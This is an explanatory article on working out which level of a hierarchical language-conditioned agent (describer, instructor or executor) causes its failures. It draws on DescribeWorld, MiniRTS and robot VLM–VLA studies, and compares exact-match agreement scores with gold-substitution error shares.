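# How to tell which level of a hierarchical agent causes its failures

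## The levels of a hierarchical agent and what they pass to each other

A hierarchical agent is an AI system that makes decisions in stages. A higher level decides what should happen next and sends a message, often a short English sentence, to a lower level, which turns it into basic actions such as moving one square or closing a gripper. Researchers have built both game players and robots this way. When such an agent fails, its developers can rarely tell from the outcome alone which level to repair.

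Suppose an agent watches a demonstration of a house being built on a field, then tries to repeat the task on a new map but builds the house on a road. This agent has three levels. The *describer* watches the demonstration and states the task in words. The *instructor* uses that description and the current state of the new map to issue one instruction after another. The *executor* turns each instruction into actions. The describer may have written "build house on road". Or it may have correctly written "build house on field", and the instructor then issued "go to road and build house". Or both texts may have been right, and the executor walked to the wrong square. All three errors would produce the same finished map, but each would need a different repair.

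### Instructor and executor

The instructor and the executor come from *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019), which used a strategy game where players mine resources, put up buildings and send out armies. Its training data, the MiniRTS data set, came from pairs of people who played as a team against rule-based opponents. One person typed orders in ordinary English and could not act in the game. The other moved the units, and their job was to carry out the orders rather than to win. Both saw the same part of the map, so they had the same information about the game but could do different things with it.

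The data set holds 5,392 games and 76,045 instructions, about 14 per game, and each instruction corresponds to roughly seven low-level actions. Some instructions are as plain as "Attack", while others, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine", take more interpreting. About two thirds of the instructions remain after removing exact duplicates, which suggests that a fixed menu of commands would have covered little of the data set.

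Hu and colleagues then trained one model to imitate each role. The executor model chooses an action for every unit, given the game state and the five most recent instructions. The instructor model maps the game state to an instruction, which in the strongest version it picks from the 500 most frequent ones. At each time step, the instructor also uses a yes-or-no classifier to decide whether to issue a new instruction or keep the old one, so it can make mistakes in timing as well as wording.

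An instructor and an executor together form a *two-level policy* (a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does). The two-level policy won 57.9 percent of games, lost 30.5 percent and drew the rest against a model that copied human actions without any instructions. Hu and colleagues also watched some of its games and sorted a few faults by level. The executor sometimes acted when it had no instruction to act on. The instructor sometimes ordered an attack with a unit the player did not own, and the executor then played poorly. Someone who looked only at the moves would probably have blamed the executor for that poor play.

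### The describer, and what each level receives

The goal of the strategy game never changes, so nobody has to tell the instructor what it is. In *One-Shot Learning from a Demonstration with Hierarchical Latent Language* (Weir, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), the task changes in each episode, and the agent has to infer it from a single demonstration. To do this, the agent has a level that the strategy-game agent did not have, called the describer.

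Weir and colleagues call their agent three-level because it has three modules: a describer, an instructor and an executor. Only two kinds of text pass between them, the description and the instructions. The describer runs once, before the agent takes its first step on a new map, and the other two modules run at every time step after that. The instructor and executor form a two-level policy much like the one in the strategy game, and they can work without the describer if the description comes from another source.

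In symbols, the three levels are three functions. Write $s$ for the state, which consists of the map and the inventory (a text list of what the agent is carrying), $a$ for an action and $r$ for a reward. The label "dem" marks the demonstration, which lasts $n$ steps. The description $D$ depends on the whole demonstration and on nothing else:

$$D = f_{\mathrm{descr}}(s^{\mathrm{dem}}_{1:n},\, a^{\mathrm{dem}}_{1:n},\, r^{\mathrm{dem}}_{1:n})$$

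The instruction at step $i$ depends on the current state, the previous instruction and the description:

$$\mathrm{Instr}_i = f_{\mathrm{instr}}(s_i,\, \mathrm{Instr}_{i-1};\, D)$$

The action at step $i$ depends on all the states so far, the earlier actions, and the instructions up to that point:

$$a_i = f_{\mathrm{exec}}(s_{1:i},\, a_{1:i-1};\, \mathrm{Instr}_{1:i})$$

$D$ does not appear in the executor's formula. The executor never sees the description or the demonstration, and knows about the task only what the instructions contain. This affected how Weir and colleagues trained the instructor. Some tasks penalize walking on a certain terrain, and the description mentions this. The instructor has to repeat the warning for the executor, as in "go to lava and place road. avoid walking on water." If the instruction omits the warning and the executor walks on water, it would be odd to blame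 the executor. The demonstration is likewise missing from the instructor's formula, so an instructor that receives a wrong description cannot check it.

The instructor and executor share the parameters of the networks that encode images and text, so the levels are less separate than the formulas suggest. During training, only the executor's errors update the image encoder, and only the instructor's errors update the text encoder. A weakness in how the agent processes the map could therefore cause errors at either level.

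Failures like the one in the opening example occurred. On tests with unfamiliar combinations, the describer sometimes got only the place in the goal wrong, writing "on field" when the demonstration had shown building on water. In another episode, the task was to build a chicken barn on a road and fetch gold ore. The instructor issued "build chicken barn on empty cell", and the agent built the barn off the road and continued until time ran out. The list of instructions does not show whether the describer's goal was already wrong. In a third episode, the instructor correctly issued "erect pig shrine", but the executor kept building iron shrines.

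### DescribeWorld and its oracle

The agent acts in DescribeWorld, a two-dimensional environment somewhat like the building game Minecraft. Each map is a randomly generated eight-by-eight grid surrounded by a wall. Cells can hold terrain (lava, field or water at the start) and objects such as trees, stones and workshops. The agent can move in four directions, pick things up, and take numbered "use" and "place" actions whose effect depends on where it stands and what it carries.

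Tasks break down into subtasks, and most subtasks have prerequisites. For example, making a stone pickaxe requires wood and stone. These dependencies are the same in every task, so an agent that has learned them can in principle reuse them in a task it has never met. The chains of prerequisites can be long. In one run in Weir and colleagues, the agent took 13 instructions and 70 steps to place diamond flooring on a field and then go to the lumbershop. It began by cutting wood, later smelted iron and made an iron pickaxe, and reached the diamond ore only at the eleventh instruction. Buildings complicate the bottom level because they need two actions in a row, one for the type of structure and one for the material. The iron shrine that should have been a pig shrine resulted from an error in this pair of actions.

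There are 10,604 unique tasks, which fall into six categories:

- navigation, where the agent has to reach a landmark;
- crafting, where it has to make or build something;
- crafting followed by navigation, such as building a house and then going to the lumbershop, the example on the project page, *DescribeWorld*;
- building on a given terrain, where the house on the field belongs;
- covering every cell of a terrain, for instance with silver flooring;
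- clearing the map of all items of some kind.

An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 300 steps. It also ends, with a large negative reward, if the agent makes the goal unattainable, for example by covering every field with other things when it needs to build on one.

Diagnosing a level requires knowing what it should have produced. DescribeWorld makes this easier than in most settings because it comes with an *oracle*, a program that has full knowledge of the task and the state and produces correct outputs for a level. DescribeWorld's oracle works out every subtask the goal requires, keeps those whose prerequisites the agent has already met, and picks the first of them in a fixed order. It repeats this until the task is done. The fixed order is not the most efficient. Weir and colleagues first had the oracle take whichever eligible subtask needed the fewest steps, but training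 became unstable because the instructor then had to learn distances on a random map as well as what the task required.

The oracle performs the demonstrations, taking small detours to step on every terrain at least once and reveal any reward or penalty. During training, it supplies the correct next instruction and action, even in states the agent has reached by its own choices, so that the agent learns what to do after straying from the oracle's path. It can also supply correct instructions during a test.

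A correct intermediate text of this kind is called a *gold reference*. The *gold description* is the correct statement of the task. In DescribeWorld, a program generates it from templates with slots for the subtask, the landmark and the terrain. The *gold instruction* is the correct next instruction for the current state. In DescribeWorld, this is the subtask the oracle chose, expressed in words, such as "go to tree and cut wood". In other settings, people write the gold references by hand.

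A gold reference is less trustworthy when there is more than one right answer. This is usually the case in the strategy game, where Hu and colleagues point out that several instructions may be reasonable at the same moment and share hardly any words. The oracle's fixed order defines a single gold instruction for each moment, so an instructor that asks for a necessary item out of turn departs from the reference even if the change does no harm.

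The *completion rate* measures the agent as a whole. It is the share of episodes in which the agent does the entire task. Weir and colleagues ran each test task 15 times, using three new maps for each of five demonstration maps. Their agent had a completion rate of 68.4 percent on a random selection of unseen tasks when it worked from its own descriptions. The measure gives no partial credit, so the agent that fetched the gold ore but misplaced the barn scores the same as one that never moved.

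### The same division in robots

Many current robots divide the work in the same way, with much larger models. The executor is usually a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps camera images and a language command to robot actions. The level above it is a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that takes images and text and produces text. Papers call this upper model a planner, controller or orchestrator; it does the instructor's job. In Google DeepMind's (2025) robot system, the upper model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, passes natural-language instructions for each step to a VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5. *τ0-VLA* (2026) has the same structure, except that its upper level can use extra computation on a subtask before passing it down. These systems normally have no describer, because a person states the task.

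A general form for these systems comes from Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, a Google DeepMind study of which parts of the design affect performance (its first author is not the Hu of the strategy game). With $D$ for the task in words, as before, it is:

$$\pi(a \mid o_{1:t}, D) = \int_l \pi_{\text{VLA}}(a \mid o_t, l)\; \pi_{\text{VLM}}(l \mid m_t, D)\, dl, \qquad m_t = \text{mem}(\phi(o_1), \dots, \phi(o_t))$$

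Here $o_t$ is what the cameras show at time $t$ and $l$ is a command such as "pick up the lime". The VLM assigns a probability to each command it might issue, the VLA assigns a probability to each action given a command, and the integral sums over all commands. In an episode, the VLM issues one command at a time, and a log can record it. The function $\phi$ may turn an image into a written description of the scene, and mem selects or condenses what has happened so far. The task $D$ appears only in the VLM's term, so the VLA, like the executor in DescribeWorld, gets information about the task only through the command.

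The question about the house also applies to one of the study's test tasks. The instruction is "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl", and the table holds a banana, a lime, an orange and an apple. If the orange ends up in the bowl, the VLM may have sent the VLA a command to pick up the orange, or it may have sent a command to pick up the lime and the VLA picked up the wrong fruit.

In the robots, the *termination condition* is harder to assign to a level. The VLM is slow, so the VLA keeps following one command until this condition returns control to the VLM. The condition can be a timer (eight seconds in the study's standard set-up), a detector that judges whether the robot has carried out the command, or the VLM's advance estimate of how long the command will take. In MiniRTS and DescribeWorld, the instructor decided when to move on. In a robot with a separate detector, a false report of success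 can send the VLM on to the next command while the lime is still on the table, and anyone dividing up the failures has to choose where to count that one.

The message between the levels can also be code or an image. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, compares natural language, which is flexible but can be ambiguous, with code, which is precise but brittle, and with images of the desired result, which carry a lot of information but take a lot of computation to generate. Natural language is currently the most popular choice, largely because the upper models already work in it. It also helps with diagnosis, because a person can read the message and write a better one.

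It is less clear whether language will stay the favourite. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares different ways of connecting VLMs to robots in more than 470,000 simulated episodes. VLMs that had to output gripper positions directly failed in most episodes, and passing language sub-goals to a VLA worked far better. But when the object positions or the task changed, the strongest VLM in that comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, did better by writing code that located objects with perception tools and called ready-made movement functions. Such a system has no learned executor that interprets instructions, and the boundary between instructor and executor is somewhere inside the program. If the program does call a VLA, the call contains a sub-goal in words, such as "pick up the red cube", which one can examine like any other instruction.

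## Scoring each level's output against a gold reference

One way to look for the faulty level is to compare what each level wrote with a gold reference, the text it should have written. An *agreement score* is the share of a level's outputs that match the reference. Weir and colleagues use the strictest version, exact match, which gives a text one if it is identical to the gold text and zero otherwise. A text with one wrong word therefore gets the same score as a description of a different task.

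The describer gets two scores. The full score requires the whole description to match, including any sentences about which terrain to avoid or seek out. The goal score covers only the first sentence, which states the task. The instructor also gets two scores, one over all the new instructions it issues and one over only the last instruction of each episode, which should finish the task. The table gives these scores and the agent's completion rate from its own descriptions, all as percentages, for the random selection of unseen tasks.

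| Task category | Describer, full | Describer, goal | Instructor, all | Instructor, last | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.9 | 0.9 | 60.1 | 85.1 | 46.5 |
| Crafting | 87.4 | 88.0 | 88.9 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Crafting, then navigation | 84.0 | 88.1 | 89.7 | 97.0 | 95.1 |
| Building on a terrain | 63.8 | 71.7 | 78.0 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| Covering a terrain | 59.5 | 84.3 | 60.7 | 52.7 | 37.9 |
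| Clearing items | 37.0 | 37.5 | 72.2 | 72.9 | 27.0 |
| All tasks | 69.3 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 79.8 | 68.4 |

Taken at face value, the scores suggest that failures come from the describer in navigation and clearing, and from the instructor in covering terrain. Weir and colleagues note that the demonstrations for navigation and clearing are unusually short, which may be why the describer does badly there.

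The instructor was evidently given gold descriptions when it was scored. It matched 85.1 percent of last instructions in navigation, which it could hardly have done using descriptions from a describer that was almost always wrong. Using gold descriptions matters because an instructor given bad ones would get a low score for the describer's mistakes.

The two describer scores differ most for covering terrain, where about a quarter of the descriptions had the right goal but a wrong or missing terrain rule. An agent that walks on penalized terrain loses reward but can still complete the task, so the goal score is the better one to compare with the completion rate.

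### Mismatches that did no harm

In navigation, the describer matched the gold text 0.9 percent of the time, yet the agent completed 46.5 percent of the tasks. Matching descriptions can account for at most 0.9 percentage points of that success rate, so at least 45.6 points came from descriptions that did not match.

Those descriptions are unlikely to be correct answers in different words, because DescribeWorld's gold texts come from templates and the describer learned from those same texts. A goal sentence that differs from the gold one almost certainly describes a different task.

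The agent may instead have succeeded by accident. With 300 steps on a map of 64 cells, an agent pursuing the wrong goal could easily cross the right landmark on the way. Weir and colleagues also trained a baseline without language, which encodes the demonstration as numbers and chooses actions directly. It completed only 25.2 percent of all tasks and 9.1 percent of those that involved building on a terrain, but 45.6 percent of the navigation tasks, which matches the figure above by coincidence. Since such a weak agent does about as well, an agent can probably make mistakes and still complete navigation tasks.

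But 45.6 percent does not measure luck alone, because the baseline saw the demonstration and may have picked up the landmark from it. Giving the agent descriptions of randomly chosen other tasks would measure accidental successes directly. The wrong descriptions also hurt performance overall, since the completion rate in navigation roughly doubles when the agent gets gold descriptions.

For the instructor, a short calculation gives a similar result. Suppose a task takes five instructions, each matches with probability 0.774 independently of the others, and any mismatch ruins the episode. The agent would then complete

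$$0.774^5 \approx 0.28,$$

or 28 percent of its tasks. For a task with 13 instructions, like the diamond flooring, the figure would be below 4 percent. In fact the agent completed 82.1 percent of all tasks from gold descriptions. With five instructions and no room for error, that would take an instructor that was right about 96 percent of the time.

So at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Mismatches may bunch together. An instructor that is lost may keep issuing wrong instructions until time runs out, which adds many mismatches to the average but only one failure. The score for last instructions avoids this problem because it counts each episode once. At 79.8 percent, it is slightly below the completion rate, which suggests that a few episodes succeeded despite a mismatch at the end. But the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence.

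Other mismatches are harmless in themselves. Some are paraphrases, which should be rare in DescribeWorld because each subtask has a single phrase. But an instruction that leaves out a terrain warning also counts as a mismatch, even if the executor was never going near that terrain. Some mismatches occur because the instructor follows a valid order of subtasks other than the oracle's, such as fetching stone before wood when the task needs both. Others are real errors from which the agent recovers. For example, the agent collects an item it does not need, but the instructor then looks at the new state and gives the right instruction. *UItron* (2025), which covers an agent that operates graphical interfaces, offers recovery as an explanation for a difference between its live and recorded tests. In a live test the agent can explore and correct itself, whereas in a comparison with a recording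 any failed step fails the task.

*GUI-Libra* (2026), on training agents for phones and websites, puts much of this into a formula. At any state several actions may be valid, but the data set records only one. A match is therefore good evidence of a valid action, while a mismatch may be an error or simply another valid choice. Let $M$ be the probability that the agent matches the recorded action, $\bar\eta$ the probability that it takes a valid action other than the recorded one, and $H$ the maximum number of steps. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which the agent visits any state more often than the recordings do. If every failed episode contains at least one invalid action, and the agent stays within states that the recordings cover, the probability of success $J$ satisfies

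$$J \ge 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \bar\eta).$$

The formula describes single-level agents, but it also applies to an instructor whose executor never fails, if instructions replace actions. With $H = 5$, $M = 0.774$ and an optimistic $C = 1$, the right-hand side is negative if every mismatch is an error, so the formula guarantees nothing. If 19 of the 22.6 points of mismatch are valid alternatives, it guarantees 82 percent. The agreement score is the same in both cases, and nobody has measured how many of the mismatches in DescribeWorld were valid.

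### Matches that did not bring success

The results for covering terrain are the reverse of those for navigation. The describer got the goal right 84.3 percent of the time and the agent completed 37.9 percent of the tasks, so at least 46.4 percent of episodes failed after a correct goal sentence. Weir and colleagues warn that the levels below still have to understand the text and act on it. Together, the describer's high score and the instructor's low score suggest looking at the instructor.

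A subtler problem is that models with nearly equal scores can differ in how often they succeed, as happened in the strategy game. Exact match would be of little use there because the game rarely has a single right instruction. Hu and colleagues therefore used log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to what the human did, so lower is better. Two of their executors differ only in how they read an instruction. One adds up the words regardless of order, and the other reads them in sequence. Their log losses are almost the same, 2.89 and 2.88, but the first won 54.2 percent of its games and the second 57.9 percent.

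An executor that ignores word order cannot tell "attack the dragon with the archer" from "attack the archer with the dragon". If such instructions are rare but important, getting them wrong could lose games while barely changing an average over all actions. That is a guess at the cause, but any average over thousands of small decisions can hide a few important errors.

Log loss ranked the executors correctly but didn't reflect the size of the differences in their win rates. An executor that treated each instruction as an indivisible symbol had a loss of 3.05 and a win rate of 49.6 percent. Going from a loss of 3.05 to 2.89 raised the win rate by 4.6 percentage points, and going from 2.89 to 2.88 raised it by another 3.7.

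For the instructors, a lower loss did not always mean a higher win rate. Two models that chose from a list of 50 instructions had the same loss, 0.638, but won 41.3 and 47.3 percent of games. A third had a worse loss, 0.662, but won 44.6 percent, more than one of the other two. Hu and colleagues caution that losses are not comparable between lists of different lengths. Their best instructor with 50 choices had a loss of 0.618 and won 47.8 percent, while the best with 500 choices had a loss of 0.826 and won 57.9 percent. Their tables give no margins of error for the win rates, so some smaller differences may be noise.

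### Better references and looser matching

Much of the recent work on correcting agreement scores concerns agents that operate phones and computers. Many of these agents have only one level, but developers score them the same way, by comparing each step with a human demonstration. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) treats the share of episodes that fully match the demonstration as a lower bound on true success and cites an agent whose success rate rose from 12 to 36 percent when its developers tested it live.

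The simplest fix is to accept outputs that mean the same thing as the reference. *BacktrackAgent* (2025) gives an example with three phone tasks. The agent succeeds at all three, but none of its action sequences matches the reference in both the place it touched and the text there. One matches if only the place counts. *ElderBench* (2026), a test of phone agents for older adults, accepts taps within 50 pixels of the reference and text that is nearly the same. Such tolerance is riskier for instructions. "Build house on field" and "build house on road" differ by one word, so a loose comparison could accept the error that a diagnosis is meant to find.

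Sometimes the reference is wrong. *AndroidControl-Curated* (2025) corrected the references in a widely used phone benchmark and scored the same models again. The measured success rate of Qwen3-VL-235B rose from 61.2 to 76.5 percent. Magma-R1 went from slightly behind Infi-GUI-R1 to almost five points ahead, so errors in the references can change which model ranks higher.

Developers can also supply several acceptable references. For *OpenCUA* (2025), annotators listed multiple valid actions at each step of 100 computer tasks, and the resulting score rose clearly with success in live tests limited to 15 steps. *ElderBench* merges several human routes through a task into one graph and accepts any complete path through it. Both methods miss valid routes that no annotator thought of. Allowing several answers in DescribeWorld would take almost no extra work, because a more lenient score could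 accept an instruction for any subtask the oracle lists as eligible.

Another option is to score an output by its effect instead of its wording. *CausGround* (2026) gives full credit to any sequence of actions that produces the required outcome and interactions, even if it differs from the reference. This is fair to the agent as a whole but makes it harder to diagnose each level, because an instruction's effect also depends on the executor. If the instructor asks for wood and none arrives, we can't tell from the check alone whether the instructor or the executor failed. *VRBench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by calculating a robot plan's outcome from geometry instead of running the plan. It divides a task into stages, such as grasping a bowl and placing it in a cabinet, and requires a fixed order only where one stage depends on another.

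Finally, a language model can act as judge. In *Robobench* (2025), the judge receives an image of the scene, a reference plan and a graph of which actions depend on which. It then simulates the candidate plan step by step, checking whether each action is possible in the state left by the previous ones. The judge can therefore accept valid plans that differ from the reference, but its accuracy depends on how well it predicts each action's effects.

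A judge that only rates how good a plan looks may be of little help. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model rate plans for simulated household tasks from 0 to 3. Across individual tasks, the correlation between rating and success never exceeded 0.181, though this may somewhat understate the value of the ratings because most of the averages were between 2.4 and 2.9, which left little variation. Plans with the same average rating also led to quite different completion rates depending on how the agent carried them out. With DeepSeek-V4 as the agent, step-by-step plans had an average rating of 2.84 and the agent completed 64 percent of the tasks. It completed only 48 percent when it received plans with the same average rating as background text and was free to depart from them.

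### How well agreement predicts success

Agreement with a recorded demonstration is a fairly poor guide to live performance, at least for phone agents. *UI-S1* (2025) compares models' scores on two benchmarks of recorded demonstrations with their success in live tests and finds only a weak correlation for each benchmark.

Part of the problem is that the usual test resets the agent to the recorded path after every step, so the agent never sees a history it produced itself. In *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the model's own reasoning and actions in the history wherever they matched the reference. Across six models, this agreement score tracked live success more closely than the usual one, though with so few models, one unusual model could change the result considerably. A similar score in *UI-S1*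 explained 93 percent of the variation in live success.

Better agreement with the reference and better performance do sometimes go together in a hierarchical robot. *τ0-VLA* lets its upper level search through possible subtasks before choosing one. On a task of sorting books by height, the share of correct next subtasks rose with search from 50.0 to 74.0 percent for starting arrangements absent from the training data. With the executor unchanged, the robot went from 6 successes in 10 trials to 9 in 10. The physical trials did not separate familiar arrangements from new ones, and with ten trials per condition, a difference of three successes could easily be chance.

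Chen and colleagues ran the most informative test for diagnosing failures by level, because every planner worked with the same executor. They tested six VLMs in turn as the planner on 50 simulated household tasks, with a VLA called π0.5 as the executor. Separately, each VLM wrote a complete path for the robot's gripper for every task, and the researchers scored these paths. The average scores ranked the six models in the same order as their completion rates, which ran from 58 percent for GPT-6 Astra to 28 percent for GPT-6 Luna.

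On individual tasks, the scores were much less reliable. When one model succeeded at a task and another failed, the successful model had the higher score 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Astra's plan for putting a piece of cake in a mixer bowl scored 99.61 out of 100, but the cake slipped out of the gripper. Luna's plan for moving an onion from a plate to a pan scored only 0.61, but the onion reached the pan.

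The executor could move the onion without any planner. From the task instruction alone, it completed 21 of the 50 tasks (42 percent), including 13 of the 14 that Luna completed. That is a higher rate than three of the six planners achieved with its help. The executor never received the paths that Chen and colleagues scored, because the VLMs guided it with instructions during the actual runs. So although their score is a good way to choose a planner, it cannot show whether the planner or the executor caused a particular failure.

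## Running the agent on gold descriptions and gold instructions

An agreement score shows how often a level's text differs from the gold text, but not how many failures the differences cause. *Gold substitution* measures this by running the agent with gold text in place of one level's output and leaving the other levels unchanged. The change in the completion rate shows how much that level's mistakes were lowering it. If the agent from the opening example builds its house on the field once it has the gold description, the describer's text caused the failure.

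### From three completion rates to error shares

The procedure takes one set of task instances and runs the agent on it three times. In DescribeWorld, these are the 15 pairings of a demonstration map with a new map for each task. Weir and colleagues set up the runs as follows:

- In the ordinary run, the describer writes the description and the instructor writes the instructions. The agent completes 68.4 percent of the tasks.
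- With gold descriptions, the instructor and executor work from the correct statement of the task. The agent completes 82.1 percent.
- With gold instructions, the oracle tells the executor what to do next. The describer and the instructor no longer have any influence, and the executor completes 97.2 percent.

The ordinary run therefore leaves 31.6 points of failure to explain. An *error share* is the part of the failure rate that a stated rule assigns to one level. The simplest rule gives each level the points that the agent gains when that level's output becomes correct, working from the top down. Writing $R$ for the completion rate in each run:

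$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{describer} &= R_{\text{gold descr}} - R_{\text{own}} = 82.1 - 68.4 = 13.7\\
\text{instructor} &= R_{\text{gold instr}} - R_{\text{gold descr}} = 97.2 - 82.1 = 15.1\\
\text{executor} &= 100 - R_{\text{gold instr}} = 100 - 97.2 = 2.8
\end{aligned}
$$

The shares always add up to the failure rate because the intermediate rates cancel. They are 43, 48 and 9 percent of all failures. Other rules would divide the same 31.6 points differently.

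Weir and colleagues do not calculate these shares. They conclude from the executor's near-perfect result that the instructor makes most of the errors when the agent follows a description, and the failure rates support this. With gold descriptions, the agent fails on 17.9 percent of runs. Replacing the instructor with the oracle lowers that rate by 15.1 percentage points, which removes 84 percent of the failures. But the conclusion applies only to runs that start from a correct description. When the agent has to work out the task for itself, the describer lowers its success rate almost as much as the instructor does.

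### Where each level loses its points

The same subtraction works for each category of task. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Task category | Own texts | Gold descriptions | Gold instructions | Describer's share | Instructor's share | Executor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 46.5 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 49.7 | −0.5 | 4.3 |
| Crafting | 85.5 | 92.0 | 98.1 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
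| Building on a terrain | 63.0 | 81.3 | 96.6 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 3.4 |
| Covering a terrain | 37.9 | about 43 | 97.3 | about 5 | about 54 | 2.7 |
| Clearing items | 27.0 | 67.4 | 95.2 | 40.4 | 27.8 | 4.8 |
| All tasks | 68.4 | 82.1 | 97.2 | 13.7 | 15.1 | 2.8 |

The table omits crafting followed by navigation, where the agent already completed 95.1 percent of tasks from its own texts and 98.5 percent from gold instructions. The 43 percent for covering terrain is an estimate based on the overall rate and the number of tasks in each category. It assumes that the completion rate for crafting followed by navigation with gold descriptions is between 95.1 and 98.5 percent.

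The agreement scores suggested that the describer was the problem in navigation and clearing, and the instructor in covering terrain. Gold substitution confirms all three and shows how large each problem is. In navigation, the describer almost never matched the gold text, but correcting it gained 49.7 points rather than 99, because the agent often reached the landmark anyway. In clearing, the instructor is also a large problem. With gold descriptions, the agent still fails about a third of those tasks, and gold instructions eliminate nearly all of those failures.

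The terrain-covering tasks show that a level can account for a small share of failures and still perform poorly. The describer stated the wrong goal in about 16 percent of these tasks, yet gold descriptions gained only about 5 points, because most of the repaired episodes still failed at the instructor. One failed run from a test with unfamiliar combinations shows how this can happen. The instructor kept ordering iron flooring after the agent had covered all the lava, and time ran out before the agent built the shrine that the task also required.

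In a version of the agent without an instructor, the executor reads the description directly. Given gold descriptions, this version completed 64.8 percent of the covering tasks, about 20 percentage points more than the full agent. It also did better on clearing tasks, completing 85.8 percent. Weir and colleagues point out that both categories require the agent to repeat a subtask a number of times that depends on the map.

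A category's overall effect also depends on how common it is. Navigation makes up less than 5 percent of the test tasks, so it contributes only 2.3 of the describer's 13.7 points. Building on a terrain makes up 40 percent and contributes 7.3. Repairing the describer on navigation, where it is worst, would therefore gain less than repairing it on building on a terrain, where it is mediocre. Covering terrain makes up only 11 percent of the tasks but contributes about 6 of the instructor's 15.1 points.

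### Negative shares, random variation and paired runs

In navigation, the instructor's share is −0.5, meaning the agent did slightly worse with the oracle's instructions than with the instructor's. A level cannot cause a negative number of failures, so a negative share needs another explanation.

The negative share here is probably noise. Weir and colleagues trained the agent with five random seeds, and the two navigation rates varied by 2.9 and 1.5 points between seeds. But a negative share can also be real, if the lower level performs worse with the gold text than with the text it replaces. For example, DescribeWorld's oracle ignores distance when it orders the subtasks. Under a tight step limit, an agent following the oracle could run out of steps on a map that it would finish with an instructor that considered distance.

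Variation between seeds also makes the overall shares uncertain. The three completion rates have spreads of 2.2, 2.5 and 1.1 points. If these are standard deviations and the three runs vary independently, the 1.4-point gap between the instructor's share and the describer's has a standard error of about 2.5, so we can't tell which of the two lowers the completion rate more. Both shares depend on the completion rate with gold descriptions, and a small error in that rate raises one share and lowers the other by the same amount. If the true rate were 83.0, the describer's share would be 14.6 and the instructor's 14.2. We can be much more confident that the executor's share is by far the smallest.

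The calculation may overstate the uncertainty, since a seed that produces a good instructor probably does well both with and without gold descriptions. Taking the difference within each seed and then averaging would account for that. On the other hand, Weir and colleagues report a spread for the instructor's agreement scores but not for the describer's. This suggests that all five agents used the same describer, in which case the spread across agents leaves out any variation from training the describer.

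Comparing the runs map by map would show how many episodes the gold descriptions fixed and how many they broke. The 13.7-point gain is only the net figure. Gold descriptions might have fixed 13.7 percent of episodes and broken none, or fixed 18 percent and broken 4.3 percent that had been succeeding by accident.

*OntoPlan* (2026) compares a robot planning system with a version that lacks a tool for querying the scene. Their success rates over 150 tasks differ by only two percentage points, but 13 tasks succeeded only with the tool and 10 only without it. *Alpha* (2026), by contrast, tests robot manipulation under injected faults and found that a scripted oracle planner and a language model succeeded in the same 33 of 60 matched episodes. The 27 failures are hard to blame on the language model's planning, since a correct plan did not prevent any of them. Over 75 pairs, the oracle succeeded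 48 times and the language model 33, but the whole difference came from 15 episodes with corrupted planner output.

DescribeWorld would suit this analysis well because the executor always takes the action to which it assigns the highest probability, so the same map and text should lead to the same actions. When an episode changes from failure to success, the new text is almost certainly the reason. A physical robot may fail and then succeed with identical instructions, so its developers would need several runs of each condition before drawing conclusions from a comparison.

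### What an oracle supplies besides correct words

The instructor's share is the gain from replacing the instructor with an oracle. Besides writing correct sentences, the oracle chooses each instruction based on what the executor has just done, decides when to issue the next one, and uses phrases the executor knows from training. Each of these can prevent failures that began with the executor, so the instructor's share can include some of the executor's failures.

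Replanning is probably the most important. Suppose the oracle issues an instruction to put flooring on a field and the executor puts it on the wrong cell. The oracle checks the state, finds the field still uncovered and issues the instruction again. After the same mistake in an ordinary run, the instructor receives a map unlike its usual inputs and may issue a useless instruction. The episode fails with the instructor and succeeds with the oracle, so the failure is attributed to the instructor, although the executor made the first mistake. It is reasonable to treat recovering from the executor's mistakes as part of the instructor's job, but then the executor's 2.8 points measure only the mistakes that even the oracle could not repair.

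A plan fixed in advance avoids this problem, but the plan itself can be wrong. The oracle agents in *LERa* (2025) followed a complete, supposedly correct plan and moved on when they could not perform an action. In two simulators they succeeded every time as long as nothing in the scene changed. In a third, ALFRED, they succeeded about 75 percent of the time, because the plans did not allow for objects hidden in drawers and other containers. These agents carried out actions almost perfectly, so the failures should be attributed to the gold plans rather than to the executor.

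Timing can shift blame in a similar way. The instructor has to predict when a new instruction is due, whereas the oracle already has that information. If the executor is slow or clumsy in carrying out the two actions that a building requires, the oracle waits until the building is finished, but an instructor might move on too early.

In their study of robot design choices, Hu and colleagues used the same VLM to write the commands throughout and changed only the timing. A success detector with access to the simulator's hidden state gave consistently good results. Letting the VLM estimate in advance how long a command would take gave the worst results, probably because the VLA's speed is hard to predict. The choice made little difference on short tasks, which do not need a sequence of commands. If an oracle supplied perfect timing as well as gold instructions, part of the gain would therefore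 come from the timing rather than the wording.

Gold text can hide an executor's weakness if the executor understands only a narrow range of phrasing. The oracle in DescribeWorld uses a single phrase for each subtask, and the executor learned from those phrases. The instructor generates its text word by word, so it can produce a correct sentence with slightly unfamiliar wording. If the executor fails on that sentence but succeeds with gold text, the test attributes the failure to the instructor, although a more robust executor would have succeeded with the original sentence.

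Modern executors can also be sensitive to wording. Of the three VLAs that Hu and colleagues tested, the worst was a small one with extra training on demonstrations from the test simulator. They suspect that this training made it less able to follow slightly reworded instructions. To check for this, one can run the executor on gold instructions in several wordings. If completion drops under some wordings, the executor is responsible for some of the lost points that gold text recovers.

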